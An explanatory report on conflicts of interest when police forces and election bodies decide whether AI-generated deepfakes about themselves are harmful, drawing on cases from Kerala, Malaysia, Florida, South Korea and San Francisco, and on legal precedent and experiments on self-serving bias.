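# Conflicts of interest when institutions decide whether AI content about them is harmful

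## The roles in a decision that AI content is harmful

AI content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or materially altered. Some of it, such as a fabricated clip of a minister or a statement forged in a police force's name, concerns institutions. An organisation that says such content has harmed its reputation, work or staff is an injured institution. Police forces, ministries, election bodies and technology companies are often injured institutions, and many of them also have the power to investigate the content, classify it as harmful or get it removed. An organisation in both positions has a conflict of interest, because its own stake could affect a judgement it is supposed to make on other grounds. A well-documented example comes from the Indian state of Kerala in the weeks before its assembly election of 9 April 2026.

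### The Kerala case

The affair began with a genuine document and did not initially involve AI. On 20 or 21 March (accounts differ), the office of Rathan U Kelkar, Kerala's Chief Electoral Officer and the Election Commission of India's senior official in the state, sent political parties a 2019 Commission letter explaining how candidates must publicise their criminal records. The bottom of the letter bore the seal of the Kerala unit of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India nationally. On 23 March the Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), which then governed Kerala, posted the letter on X and asked whether the Commission had given up pretending to be neutral.

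Kelkar's office confirmed the letter was authentic and called the seal a "clerical error". According to South First's *BJP seal on Election Commission document sparks row in Kerala* (2026), the office explained that the BJP had asked for clarification of the 2019 rules and handed in its own stamped photocopy. Staff overlooked the stamp and forwarded the copy to everyone else. The office said it had withdrawn the letter on 21 March, and it suspended the assistant section officer who handled the file.

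On 24 March the cyber wing of the Kerala Police sent a notice to the social media platforms. State police normally answer to the state government, but during an election campaign, while rules called the Model Code of Conduct are in force, they answer to the Election Commission. In the notice, which South First's *Shooting the messenger* (2026) quotes at length, the police complained of a post that "blatantly insults the Election Commission of India" and undermines "communal harmony", the Indian term for peace between religious communities. They cited section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act 2000, under which authorities notify platforms of unlawful content, and Rule 3(1)(d) of the Information Technology Rules 2021. They described the letter as a superseded document that carried a party's seal by mistake, and so accepted that it was real while demanding its removal. In another passage,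 which The Wire (2026) printed, they also told all media outlets to delete the letter from their archives.

The police listed posts by journalists and opposition politicians, among others. Instagram blocked a post by the news site Scroll, and Onmanorama's *Pinarayi Vijayan targets ECI over ‘BJP seal’ row* (2026) names Mahua Moitra, a member of the national parliament, among those who reportedly received notices. Kelkar told South First that the Commission had instructed the cyber police to act on misinformation and breaches of the code, and that the police had a "right to act". He also said he did not know about the notice or why the police had issued it.

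A day later, at 12.50 pm on 25 March, an X account in the name of Laxmi N Raju posted an AI video of one minute and 17 seconds that depicted Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, and referred to the row over the seal. According to Kerala Kaumudi's *Defamatory video targeting Prime Minister Narendra Modi and CEC* (2026), the police acted on the Commission's instructions and gave X three hours to remove the video. X did not remove it, and late that night the police opened a criminal case against the account and X Corp. ETV Bharat's *Case Registered Against X Platform Over 'Defamatory' AI Video Against PM, ECI* (2026) lists charges under sections 352 (insult intended to provoke a breach of the peace), 336 (forgery), 353 (statements conducing to public mischief), 174 (undue influence or personation at an election) and 3(5) (common intention) of the Bharatiya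 Nyaya Sanhita, India's penal code, and section 66C (identity theft) of the Information Technology Act.

Kerala's Chief Minister, Pinarayi Vijayan of the CPI(M), objected on 26 March. He said that anyone would criticise such a mistake and that sending the police after the critics showed intolerance. The Week's *Police action on EC orders on BJP seal issue shows intolerance* (2026) quotes him as saying of the Commission, "It has to remove itself from such decisions." In a letter to Kelkar the same day, he argued that criticism counts as free expression so long as it does not become indecent, defamatory or personal, according to ThePrint's *Kerala CM writes to CEO, slams action against critics* (2026). Vijayan had a stake in the dispute, since his party had published the letter and was fighting to stay in office. But his objection to the Commission's role in the decision would have the same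 force from anyone else.

### Five roles

Deciding that content is harmful involves five roles, even when one office fills them all. A complainant reports the content as harmful. An investigator finds out who made it, whether it is authentic and how far it has spread. An adjudicator decides whether it meets the standard for harmful or unlawful content. An enforcer carries out the decision, and a reviewer hears challenges to the decision and can reverse it.

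| Role | Posts showing the genuine letter | The AI video |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant | Election Commission | Election Commission; on paper, a police inspector |
| Investigator | Cyber police, under the Commission's control | Cyber police, under the Commission's control |
| Adjudicator | Cyber police | Cyber police for the removal demand; a court for the criminal charges |
| Enforcer | Facebook and Instagram, which complied; X, only in part | X, which refused |
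| Reviewer | A court, if the user brought a case | A court, if X or the user brought a case |

The content was about the Commission, which also gave the instruction to act. The police who judged the content answered to the Commission that month. For the AI video, the police formally separated two of the roles. Kerala Kaumudi names Inspector M.K. Shaji as the complainant and Inspector T.S. Sivaprakash as the investigating officer. The separation was weak because both belonged to the same force and so answered to the Commission.

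The two kinds of content differ most in who judged them. The police sent the papers on the AI video to a court, so somebody outside the Commission's chain of command would eventually have to decide whether the user or X had committed an offence. For the posts of the letter, the police notice was the only judgement anybody made before the platforms acted. The police defended the institution's standing in both cases, although the letter was authentic and the video was synthetic. They said that circulating the letter undermined the Commission's integrity, and that the video could mislead the public and weaken the credibility of constitutional bodies.

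Whether a post stayed up depended largely on which company hosted it. *EC circular row intensifies in Kerala as police crack down*, in Udaya News, reports that the police sent notices concerning 270 X handles, 200 Facebook pages and 90 Instagram accounts. Facebook and Instagram removed posts, while several stayed up on X. Kerala Kaumudi later counted 320 posts removed on Facebook, 59 on Instagram and 40 on X, which fits the same pattern, though these figures count posts rather than accounts. X also told its users about the notices, as is its policy, and many learned of the police demand that way. Here the enforcer acted as an informal check on the adjudicator, but that check depends on a company's willingness to take the legal risk, and X became a criminal defendant over the video within hours.

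Review was the weakest part of the arrangement. On 27 March it emerged that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had blocked in India an interview with V.D. Satheesan, the leader of the opposition in Kerala. Kelkar called the blocking "accidental". He said that the police had asked Meta only to remove abusive comments under the video, and that his office and the police had both asked Meta to restore it (South First, *‘Accidental’ takedown, lingering questions*, 2026). The complaining side quickly caught this error itself, but the error affected one of the best-known politicians in the state, in the middle of a campaign.

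In November 2025, at the request of the Kerala Police, Facebook blocked in India the whole account of N. Madhavan Kutty, a veteran journalist with about 6,000 followers. He had to go to the Kerala High Court, which ordered the account restored on 31 July 2026. Bar and Bench's *Social media account can't be blocked because some posts are objectionable* (2026) describes an interim order on the narrow ground that the authorities had objected to only some posts and had apparently exceeded their powers by blocking the whole account. The judge left the police free to send Meta the addresses of the particular posts they wanted removed.

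The Commission's officials also investigated themselves and found fault. Onmanorama's *BJP seal row* (2026) reports that P.B. Nooh, an additional chief electoral officer, inquired into the seal, and that Kelkar then took the Deputy Chief Electoral Officer and a section officer off election duty. An internal inquiry can therefore have consequences for the institution's own staff. However, Nooh's task was to find out how the seal got onto the letter and who was responsible, not whether the posts about it should be removed, a question in which the Commission's critics had the larger stake.

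### Takedown, safe harbour and the range of responses

A takedown is the removal of content by a platform, or the blocking of access to it. A block can apply in only one country. Satheesan's interview stayed on Facebook, but viewers in India could not open it, and Madhavan Kutty's account still worked abroad.

Platforms usually comply with official notices because of safe harbour, a platform's legal protection from liability for what its users post. In India, section 79 of the Information Technology Act provides this protection. According to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025), the Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* that platforms are not responsible for user content unless a court or the government specifically orders its removal. A platform that ignores such an order may lose the protection and be held liable for the post. Scroll's *Kerala Police orders social media platforms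 to remove posts carrying EC letter* (2026) reports that the police warned platforms in their notices that they would be liable for abetment if they left the posts up.

In February 2026, India cut the deadline for acting on flagged unlawful content from 36 hours to three, in the same amendments that brought AI content expressly within the rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Three hours leaves a platform little time to check whether a notice is right. The platform also has an incentive to remove the post, because wrongly removing it annoys one user, while wrongly keeping it may lead to prosecution. As a result, a police notice works in practice much like a ruling, although formally it only informs the platform that content is unlawful.

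An injured institution can seek removal of the content, publish a rebuttal and leave the content up, seek a label that tells viewers the item is synthetic, or press for prosecution. During the 2026 elections, the Election Commission of India required parties to put such labels on their own AI campaign material and to disclose who had made it, according to the state broadcaster's news service (News On AIR, 2026). An April 2026 press note from the Commission (Election Commission of India, 2026) groups removals, criminal cases, clarifications and rebuttals in a national total of over 11,000 posts. In Kerala, the response went from a rebuttal on 23 March to removal demands on 24 March and a criminal case on 25 March.

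A conflict of interest does more damage at some of these points than at others. Readers don't expect a rebuttal to be impartial. Kelkar's explanation of the photocopy came from an interested party, but readers could compare it with the letter and decide for themselves. A takedown prevents that comparison by removing the content. A label falls in between because it leaves the content up but attaches a verdict, and a wrong verdict from an official source may be hard to correct. Prosecution threatens the speaker with the heaviest consequences, but it is also the response that routinely involves a judge. In Kerala, the institution's own judgement had the most influence over responses of middling severity, where the sanction was lighter and the decision quick.

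### What AI changes

Institutions complained about hostile publications long before generative AI, but convincing fakes are now cheaper to make. In November 2025, police in Bengaluru opened a case against a single Instagram user over an AI clip, styled as a news broadcast, in which the Deputy Chief Minister of Karnataka appeared to push the Chief Minister. *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Indian Politicians, FIR Filed* (2025), an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records the case. Anyone can now make an event that never happened look like reported news. This gives injured institutions a stronger argument for acting quickly, since a rebuttal that arrives after polling day does little for a candidate.

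The other change is that somebody has to decide whether an item is AI content. The question did not arise with the Kerala letter, because the office that sent it could confirm it, but it arises all the time with video. In July 2026 a social media official of the BJP complained to police in Maharashtra about a clip of the minister Piyush Goyal. The official had compared the clip with a news agency's original and concluded that someone had manipulated it or generated it with AI, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra cyber police register FIR over AI-generated videos targeting PM Modi* (2026). This method is sound where an original exists, and anyone can repeat it, but here the complainant applied it. In November a BJP delegation in Delhi alleged that someone had used AI to alter a real speech in a video of the party's president, Nitin Nabin. The delegation asked the police for a forensic examination,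 as Prokerala's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026) reports. The answer matters because a politician who regrets a genuine remark has good reason to make the same allegation.

Content can also be removed before the question of harm is settled. After two BJP supporters in Hyderabad complained about altered and AI-generated images of the Prime Minister, police opened cases on 29 July 2026. Singh (2026), in *Meta India head named in FIR over posts targeting PM*, found all the reported links inactive by the following evening, while the investigation into the content's origin was still under way. The first description of the content also tends to persist. The OECD's entry on the Kerala video, *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission*, has a machine-written summary that states as fact that the video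 "threatened public trust and election integrity". That was the assessment of a police force under the command of the body the video mocked or maligned, and no court had yet ruled on it.

The pattern did not depend on who was in power, either. Satheesan, whose interview Meta had blocked in March, became Chief Minister after the election. In August he denied that his government had told Meta to remove critical posts. In November his Home Minister, Ramesh Chennithala, told the state assembly that platforms had received notices over images that appeared to be AI-edited or morphed, some of them of the Chief Minister and other ministers. The police sent the notices through Sahyog, the national home ministry's portal for such notices. The New Indian Express' *Contradictory stands of Keralam CM, home minister on government role* (2026) reports that 15,627 posts or links were removed under the new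 government. Prokerala's *Amid Rahul's democracy jibes at Centre, Cong-led UDF govt quietly removes 15,627* (2026) describes all of them as critical of ministers, but Chennithala's reply, as reported, does not break down the total, and some removals followed complaints from private individuals.

Some overlap between the five roles is unavoidable. An election body that spots a forged notice giving the wrong polling date has to be able to complain about it, and somebody with police powers has to be able to trace the forger. This leaves open when combining the roles becomes a problem and in which role an institution's own stake does the most harm. It also leaves open who, if not the injured institution, can decide better within the hours or days when the decision still matters.

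## When an institution is the injured party

The Kerala police said they acted on the Election Commission's behalf because people had insulted it and because a synthetic video could mislead voters. Institutions that complain about AI content often treat such reasons as one. Separating them helps because they concern harm to different people and need different evidence.

AI content about an institution can cause four kinds of injury. It can damage the institution's reputation by making people think worse of it. It can disrupt operations by setting off a false alarm, tying up staff or stopping a service from working. It can frighten or humiliate individual staff, as it might anybody else. It can also injure the public when somebody uses the institution's name, face or paperwork to deceive people, in which case the institution is mostly the means of deception.

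A robbery on the South Korean island of Jeju is a clear case of this injury through impersonation. On 27 May 2026, a man showed a woman a police identity card he had forged with AI, said he had come to carry out a search, and took cash and jewellery worth about three million won. Kim Dong-hyun (2026) reports for iNews24 that the Jeju District Court gave him two years in prison, suspended for four, and that the judges counted the damage to public trust in the police against him. The judges therefore recognised an injury to the police, but they also had a victim and a defendant who admitted the charges, and they could convict him without asking the police about their own standing.

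Police in the Malaysian state of Johor investigated an AI video of their chief partly as attempted cheating. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Viral video involving Johor police chief fabricated using AI technology* reports that an officer from the force's media unit made the complaint and that the chief referred to "fraudulent or defamatory purposes." The defamation would be the force's own grievance, though fraud has victims outside the police.

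### An arrest in Malaysia and a break-in in Florida

At about 12.50 pm on 16 April 2026, an officer at the police station in Merlimau, a small town in Malaysia, saw a TikTok video of two policemen leading a woman, apparently in handcuffs, past a building with the station's name on it. The officer lodged a report at 1.04 pm, and the police of Jasin, the district that includes Merlimau, opened an investigation the same day. According to Malay Mail, the district police chief, Lee Robert, said that preliminary inquiries suggested that AI had been used. His officers were investigating improper use of network facilities, under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, and criminal defamation, which carries up to two years in jail.

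It is hard to say who was hurt. The police did not identify any real officer or real woman in the clip, and making an arrest does not obviously discredit a police station. Lee explained, according to the national news agency Bernama, that the content "could potentially tarnish" the image of the national force and of the station. The force was therefore predicting what viewers might think of the force itself. An outsider could easily have taken the case. Malaysia has a communications regulator that administers the 1998 Act, the police already had the name of the TikTok account, and a local officer is no better placed than anyone else to answer the technical question of whether a clip is synthetic.

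The Florida case is nearly the reverse. On 24 March 2026, a man approached a sheriff's deputy inside a shop in Lake Mary and showed him a three-second video of people getting into his marked patrol car outside. The deputy checked the car and found nothing disturbed. Investigators then saw on the shop's surveillance footage that nobody had gone near it, according to the Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026). The man also filmed the deputy running into the car park with his hand on his weapon, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Deepfake video that triggered real deputy response leads to arrest*. James Copenhaver, a former sheriff's detective, told the station that if a bystander had stopped beside the car to tie a shoe, the deputy would probably have put that person on the ground at gunpoint.

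This was an injury to operations, with some danger to the deputy and to anyone near the car. The evidence came from a shop's cameras and from the prankster himself. Sheriff Dennis Lemma mentioned damage to reputations in his statement, but a court can try all four charges without deciding whether the video harmed anyone's reputation. Two of the charges are felonies, fabricating physical evidence and unlawful use of a two-way communication device, and two are misdemeanours that concern lying to the police about a crime. The Sheriff's Office investigated a deception of its own deputy, so the roles of victim and investigator overlapped here too, but another force could have checked its work from the same footage.

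The accused, a 22-year-old content creator, had allegedly played similar tricks on private people. WPTV's *Lake Worth Beach man facing charges for using AI video* reports that in October a man showed a woman an AI video of somebody stealing her truck and tried to persuade her to leave with him to catch the thief. Some weeks later, West Palm Beach police recorded the accused admitting he had made an AI image of a shopper kissing another woman, which he had shown to the shopper's wife. On 30 November he allegedly startled a petrol station clerk with a video of a body being dragged away. Police arrested him that night for resisting an officer, not over the AI videos. Dave Aronberg, a former state attorney, told WPTV that no criminal law was "directly on point".

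The Sheriff's Office had an arrest warrant within three days of the trick on the deputy. Part of the difference between the two cases is legal, since reporting a false offence to the police is a crime and lying to a shopper usually is not. Different police forces also handled the cases. Still, the woman with the truck feared an ambush, and her injury looks at least as serious as the deputy's. Her case depended on whether someone else thought the trick worth prosecuting and could find a law that applied.

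### Fake bodycam footage in South Korea

From October 2025, a channel called Patrol 24 Hours published what looked like body-camera footage of South Korean police. In one clip, officers restrained a live-streamer roughly, and commenters asked whether this was excessive, according to Financial News' *Suppressing Civil Liberties* (2025). Financial News linked the commenters' confusion to the recent increase in body-camera use by police in the capital region. On 2 February 2026, a provincial police agency announced that it had arrested a man in his thirties. The Asia Business Daily's *Not a Police Bodycam?* reports more than 30 million views in total.

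The man had written in the YouTube channel's description that the videos were AI adaptations of real events and had nothing to do with the actual police. He put no such notice in the clips themselves, and investigators found that he had removed their AI watermarks. Since the clips spread on Instagram, TikTok and Facebook, most viewers had no reason to read the description. These facts are evidence of deception regardless of one's opinion of the police.

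The police gave a different reason for the arrest, a serious risk to public trust in law enforcement and public institutions. Outsiders could check part of that claim, since the comments show that people believed the clips were real and judged real officers by them. The clips may also have disrupted police work, because some viewers filed complaints with the National Police Agency about events that had never happened, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTuber arrested after AI generated bodycam videos*. The police could count those complaints and the hours spent on them, which would be better evidence than a general statement about trust. Their published reasons also leave out other people whom the clips may have harmed. The titles included a Chinese national causing a disturbance and a cross-dressing man in a women's changing room, and the groups that such clips caricature have no police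 agency of their own to act for them.

The choice of charge was awkward because of an earlier ruling by the Constitutional Court of Korea. In *Criminal Penalty on False Communication* (2010), the court voted seven to two to strike down a provision of South Korea's Framework Act on Telecommunications that punished "false communication" intended to harm the public interest with up to five years in prison. The case involved a fabricated image of police crime, about fifteen years before the bodycam channel. One of the two petitioners had made the image and posted it with a false claim that police had raped a woman during the 2008 protests against American beef imports. The other, an online commentator, had written that the country's foreign currency reserves had run out.

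The majority found the words "public interest" too vague for a criminal law. They reasoned that whether a statement harms the public interest depends on the values of the person judging it, and that lawyers disagree about it as much as anyone else. Five justices added that people unsure what the law prohibited would keep quiet. The two dissenters thought the meaning clear enough. They argued that falsehoods spread widely online, that users cannot correct them quickly, and that long public arguments over them are burdensome.

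The legislature never replaced the offence, and Financial News doubted in December 2025 that the channel's operator could be punished. The police believed he had sent false information to benefit himself or others or to cause harm. That wording matches a neighbouring paragraph of the same article, which the court left in force and which carries up to three years in prison. If that is the charge, prosecutors must show that he meant to profit or to harm somebody. Harm to trust in the police would be enough only if they could treat the police as the injured party. The case also involved other accusations, including taking part in an unlicensed futures-trading scheme and selling AI pornography, so a conviction would not necessarily mean that the videos were criminal.

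Proof of profit may be easier to find than proof of lost trust. In July 2026, police in Busan sent prosecutors the case of a YouTuber who had made, among other things, an AI video of "Chinese police" beating people at a protest in the Jamsil district of Seoul. The police found that he had earned more than ten million won from repeated false posts (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). Payment records don't depend on anyone's opinion of the police. However, South Korea has a single national police agency, so investigators from another city are not outsiders, though the prosecutors who receive such cases are closer to being outsiders.

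### A police sergeant's clip in San Francisco

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, has its own police force. In late 2025 a six-second AI clip circulated in its officers' group chats, showing the chief, Kevin Franklin, pinning a badge on a smiling officer in a turban, then turning the turban over to reveal a pistol. Managers learned of the clip when the officer it depicted complained. Hoodline's *BART Cop's Holiday Deepfake Turns Turban Into Gun, Rocks SF Police Ranks* (2026), which relays reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, says that according to confidential sources a sergeant admitted making the clip. The sergeant spent several weeks on administrative leave, then returned to a supervisory post while the officer in the clip was still on stress-related leave.

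The clip most clearly harmed the Sikh officer, and his complaint and leave are evidence of this independent of management's opinion. The chief also appeared in it without his consent, but the clip did not attribute invented words to anyone or cause alarm.

BART's interest was also the opposite of that of the Merlimau police. A force investigating an outsider who mocked it has a reason to find the harm serious, but one investigating its own sergeant over a racist joke may prefer to end the matter quietly, since a full public account would further damage its reputation. BART has not published its full findings or announced any discipline beyond the reported leave. The officers' union urged members to delete potentially offensive images from their phones, which could also remove evidence of who had passed the clip on. BART did have an outside investigator available, the Office of the Independent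 Police Auditor, which people can ask for a further review if they want to challenge an officer's conduct.

### Whether a public body has a reputation to protect

Merlimau is the only one of these four cases that rests on reputation alone, and in some legal systems the police there could not have sued over it. The leading English case is *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers Ltd* (1993). The council sued for libel over articles that the Sunday Times published in September 1989 about share deals involving the council's pension fund. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had to decide whether a local authority could sue for libel over words about how it governs.

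The judges held unanimously that the council could not sue. The Independent quoted Lord Keith, who gave the leading judgment, as saying that any governmental body "should be open to uninhibited public criticism", and reported his concern that the threat of legal action would stifle critics. The court decided this as a preliminary issue, before any trial of whether the articles were true, so the rule stops the council's claim even if the allegations are false. People who work for a council still have some protection. When the Court of Appeal reached the same result a year earlier, Statewatch's *The right to criticise* pointed out that the council's former leader, David Bookbinder, could still sue as an individual.

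The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position in *OOO Memo v. Russia* (2022). The administration of the Volgograd region had sued an online media company over an interview that criticised some of its actions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict it only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues one of the legitimate aims listed in the article, and is necessary in a democratic society. One listed aim is protecting "the reputation or rights of others". Governments usually lose such cases on necessity, but Russia lost because its restriction had no legitimate aim. JMW's *The public interest in scrutinising public authorities (OOO Memo v Russia)* (2022) quotes the passage in which the court therefore saw no need to consider necessity.

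The court distinguished an executive body from a company, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *A court decision ordered the media to withdraw articles*. A company competes for customers and may defend its reputation in the marketplace, but a large taxpayer-funded body with state power has no comparable interest. On this view, a technology company could have a claim over AI content about it where a ministry would not. Individual members of a public body can still sue in their own names if readers could easily identify them.

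The court later applied the ruling to a police authority. The interior department of the Omsk region had won damages and a published rebuttal over statements about unnamed police officers, and the European Court of Human Rights again found that protecting the department's "business reputation" was not a legitimate aim. The Merlimau complaint was similar, involving unnamed officers and a force anxious about its image. Malaysia is not bound by the Convention, and neither ruling prevents a public body from asking a platform to take something down, but they remove protecting its own reputation as a reason for asking.

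### Fabrications that damage public services

In OOO Memo, judges Ravarani, Serghides and Lobov (2022) agreed in a joint concurring opinion that Russia had violated Article 10, but rejected the finding that the suit had no legitimate aim. They faulted the domestic courts for not justifying the interference. Their approach would let a public body cite the protection of its reputation as a legitimate aim, but require it to prove in each case that the restriction was needed.

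That approach has some appeal for fabricated footage. Lord Keith was protecting criticism, and readers of the Derbyshire articles could see that a newspaper was making an allegation, but a viewer who believes a clip came from a police camera does not know that anyone is alleging anything. Some fabrications also harm the service itself, not only the pride of the people who run it. The deputy in Lake Mary responded to a crime that was not happening. A householder who has read about the Jeju robbery has good reason to delay letting in a real officer, which could matter in an emergency.

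The law can deal with most of this without giving public bodies a right to a good name. The Florida charge was for a false report, and the Jeju court punished a robbery. Such offences protect the police and the public against deceptions with identifiable consequences, and they apply equally to fakes that make the police look good. Investigators can lose sight of this when they class everything as false information. Among the February 2026 cases listed in The Asia Business Daily's *Police Intensify Crackdown on Middle East Fake News*, one person had posted a false statement on share taxes in the president's name, and another had claimed that the government deliberately started a fire at a state facility. The first could lead investors to sell shares because of a policy that did not exist. The second is an accusation against the government, however baseless, and police who answer to that government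 are badly placed to judge how harmful it is.

Loss of trust is the hardest injury to classify, because it begins as damage to an institution's reputation and may end up disrupting its operations. People who believe the bodycam clips might stop calling the police or refuse to give evidence. That is plausible, and researchers outside the force could test it with surveys or records of emergency calls. But genuine footage of police brutality also lowers trust, so a fall in trust can justify action against a video only if the video is also false. The institution often holds the best evidence of whether it is. The Merlimau station's custody records, for instance, could show whether officers had brought in a handcuffed woman that day. A station can provide its records as evidence and let someone else decide what they prove.

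## Conflict of interest and the rule against judging one's own cause

An injured institution that could hand its records to somebody else may ask why it should. Its officers may be honest, they know more about the matter than an outsider does, and perhaps nobody has ever shown that they decided wrongly. The usual answer is that they have a conflict of interest. The term describes the officers' position rather than their conduct, though people often hear it as an accusation.

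### Conflict, bias and bad faith

Over many cases, a biased official decides in favour of one side more often than the evidence warrants. Bad faith depends on what the official knows. An official who demands the removal of a post he knows to be lawful acts in bad faith, whereas a biased official usually believes what he says. The appearance of bias depends on what a reasonable observer would suspect. As Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity*, American federal judges must step aside whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", so even a perfectly fair judge may have to do so.

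A conflict of interest can exist without any of these. The Election Commission of India had one over the Kerala letter regardless of what its officials thought of the posts or whether every removal was right. The Merlimau police had one too, though they may well have been correct that their clip was synthetic. People with nothing to gain from a decision can still be biased.

Lawyers write rules about conflicts of interest largely because outsiders can see such conflicts. They can learn that an inspector works for the force that made the complaint without knowing what he thinks. Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, quotes a related distinction, in which impartiality is a tribunal's approach to its cases and independence is the structure that secures that approach. Legislators can prescribe the structure, but they can do little more than ask tribunals to be impartial.

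Orth (2023) finds the rule in the Corpus Juris Civilis, the compilation of Roman law made about 1,500 years ago. Lawyers still quote it in Latin as *nemo iudex in sua causa*, no one should be judge in his own cause. The leading common-law precedent, *Bonham's Case* (1610), concerned an institution, a college of physicians with the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without a licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that its censors were "judges, ministers, and parties" at the same time, as Vermeule (2012) recounts in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the maxim is much overrated, and his essay contains most of the serious replies to it.

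### The argument and a worked example

Self-adjudication means that an institution decides whether the content it complains of is harmful or unlawful. The argument against it has three premises: the institution has a stake in the answer, a stake shifts judgement (often without the judge noticing), and outsiders cannot easily detect the shift because biased and fair decisions tend to look alike on paper. If all three are true, someone without a stake should decide.

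A second argument doesn't depend on psychology. Vermeule quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that even if a man were fit to arbitrate in his own cause, equity gives each party an equal benefit, so if one is to be judge, the other must be too. On this view, the Kerala police had no better claim to rule on Scroll's Instagram post than Scroll did. Because this argument is about fairness, a record of accurate decisions doesn't answer it. But it also doesn't show how much damage self-adjudication does, which a legislator needs to know to weigh that damage against speed or cost.

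A small model gives a sense of the size. The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a judge thinks there is a probability *p* that a post is false and harmful. Leaving up a harmful post does harm *H*, and removing a legitimate one causes a loss *L*, which falls on the speaker and the readers. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *pH*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. An impartial judge removes the post when the first cost is larger, which works out as

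*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

An injured institution differs in two ways. It suffers some discomfort *R* from any critical post, true or false, and it feels only a share *s* of the loss that removal causes to others. For this institution leaving the post up costs *pH* + *R*, removing it costs (1 − *p*)*sL*, and it removes the post when

*p* > (*sL* − *R*) / (*sL* + *H*).

Suppose *L* and *H* are both 10, *s* is 0.5 and *R* is 2. The impartial judge removes posts that are more likely than not to be harmful, a threshold of 0.5. The institution's threshold is (5 − 2)/(5 + 10), or 0.2. Suppose also that there are 100 posts, spread evenly over all values of *p*. The table also gives the results when only one of the two differences is present. The last column adds 10 for every mistake of either kind and leaves out *R*, on the view that a public body's discomfort at criticism isn't a harm anyone should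 prevent.

| Who decides | Threshold | Posts removed | Legitimate posts removed | Harmful posts left up | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial judge | 0.50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 250 |
| Judge who dislikes criticism (*R* = 2, *s* = 1) | 0.40 | 60 | 18 | 8 | 260 |
| Judge who feels half the speaker's loss (*R* = 0, *s* = 0.5) | 0.33 | 67 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 278 |
| Injured institution (both) | 0.20 | 80 | 32 | 2 | 340 |

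The institution removes more than twice as many legitimate posts as the impartial judge. It also leaves up far fewer harmful ones, so its officers could sincerely regard their record as good. Indifference to the speaker does more damage here than dislike of criticism, and the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If *R* rose to 5, the threshold would fall to zero and the institution would remove everything.

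In this model, outsiders would also find the shift hard to detect. Of the 80 posts the institution removes, 48 (60 per cent) are harmful, compared with 75 per cent of those the impartial judge removes. An auditor who sampled the institution's removals would therefore find most of them justified. The auditor could not detect the shift from a single removal, and would need a large sample and agreement about which posts were harmful.

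### Victims and bystanders

Experimenters have tested whether having a stake shifts judgement. In a 2004 paper, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, economists at the University of Zurich, compared how victims and bystanders punish the same wrong. In one game, a student had 100 points, worth real money, and could give some to a second student, who had none. The second student then received 50 points to spend on punishment, and each point spent took three from the target. In one condition, recipients could punish the student who had shortchanged them, while in the other they could punish only a giver from a different pair, whose choice had not affected them.

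For every 10 points a gift fell short of an even split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and bystanders about 2.1. A stingy giver therefore lost money when facing a victim but still profited when facing a bystander.

In a second game, two students each received 10 points, which they could keep or pass to the other. The experimenters tripled any points passed, so the pair earned the most if both passed. Among students who had passed on their points, 69 per cent punished a partner who kept his, and almost as many, 68 per cent, punished a stranger who had done the same to somebody else. But the victims spent an average of 9.2 points on punishment, more than double the bystanders' 3.7.

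Victims spent almost nothing on punishing partners who had behaved well (0.67 points, against 0.59 for bystanders), so having a stake didn't lead them to see offences where none existed. But every player knew exactly what the others had done, whereas people who quarrel over AI content often disagree about what happened. Fehr and Fischbacher also didn't show that the bystanders' level of punishment was the correct one. It was too low to make cheating unprofitable, so one could as easily conclude that bystanders care too little.

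The students also had to give up money to punish, whereas a police force gives up almost nothing when it sends a takedown notice to a platform. That would tend to make institutions more willing to act than the students were.

### Self-serving estimates

A stake can also distort what people believe about the facts. The model above leaves this out because its institution estimates *p* correctly. The best-known evidence is a mock lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Pairs of students read the same case materials about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the plaintiff sought $100,000, and then tried to settle. If they failed, they received whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same materials. Some students learned which side they were on before reading, and others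 only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their sides beforehand, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, who earned money or marks for guessing the judge's award accurately. Plaintiffs still guessed, on average, almost $22,000 more than the defendants they were paired with, and the judge's actual award was $30,560. Students who were merely posturing would have given the experimenters an honest number to earn the reward, so the gap points to bias rather than bad faith.

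Half the pairs in the 1997 study also had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. The gap between their guesses shrank to less than $5,000, and only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, against 35 per cent of the others. The study had only 49 pairs, and these percentages represent one failure and nine, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In earlier work, the researchers had found that only telling people about the bias had no effect. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were not biased themselves.

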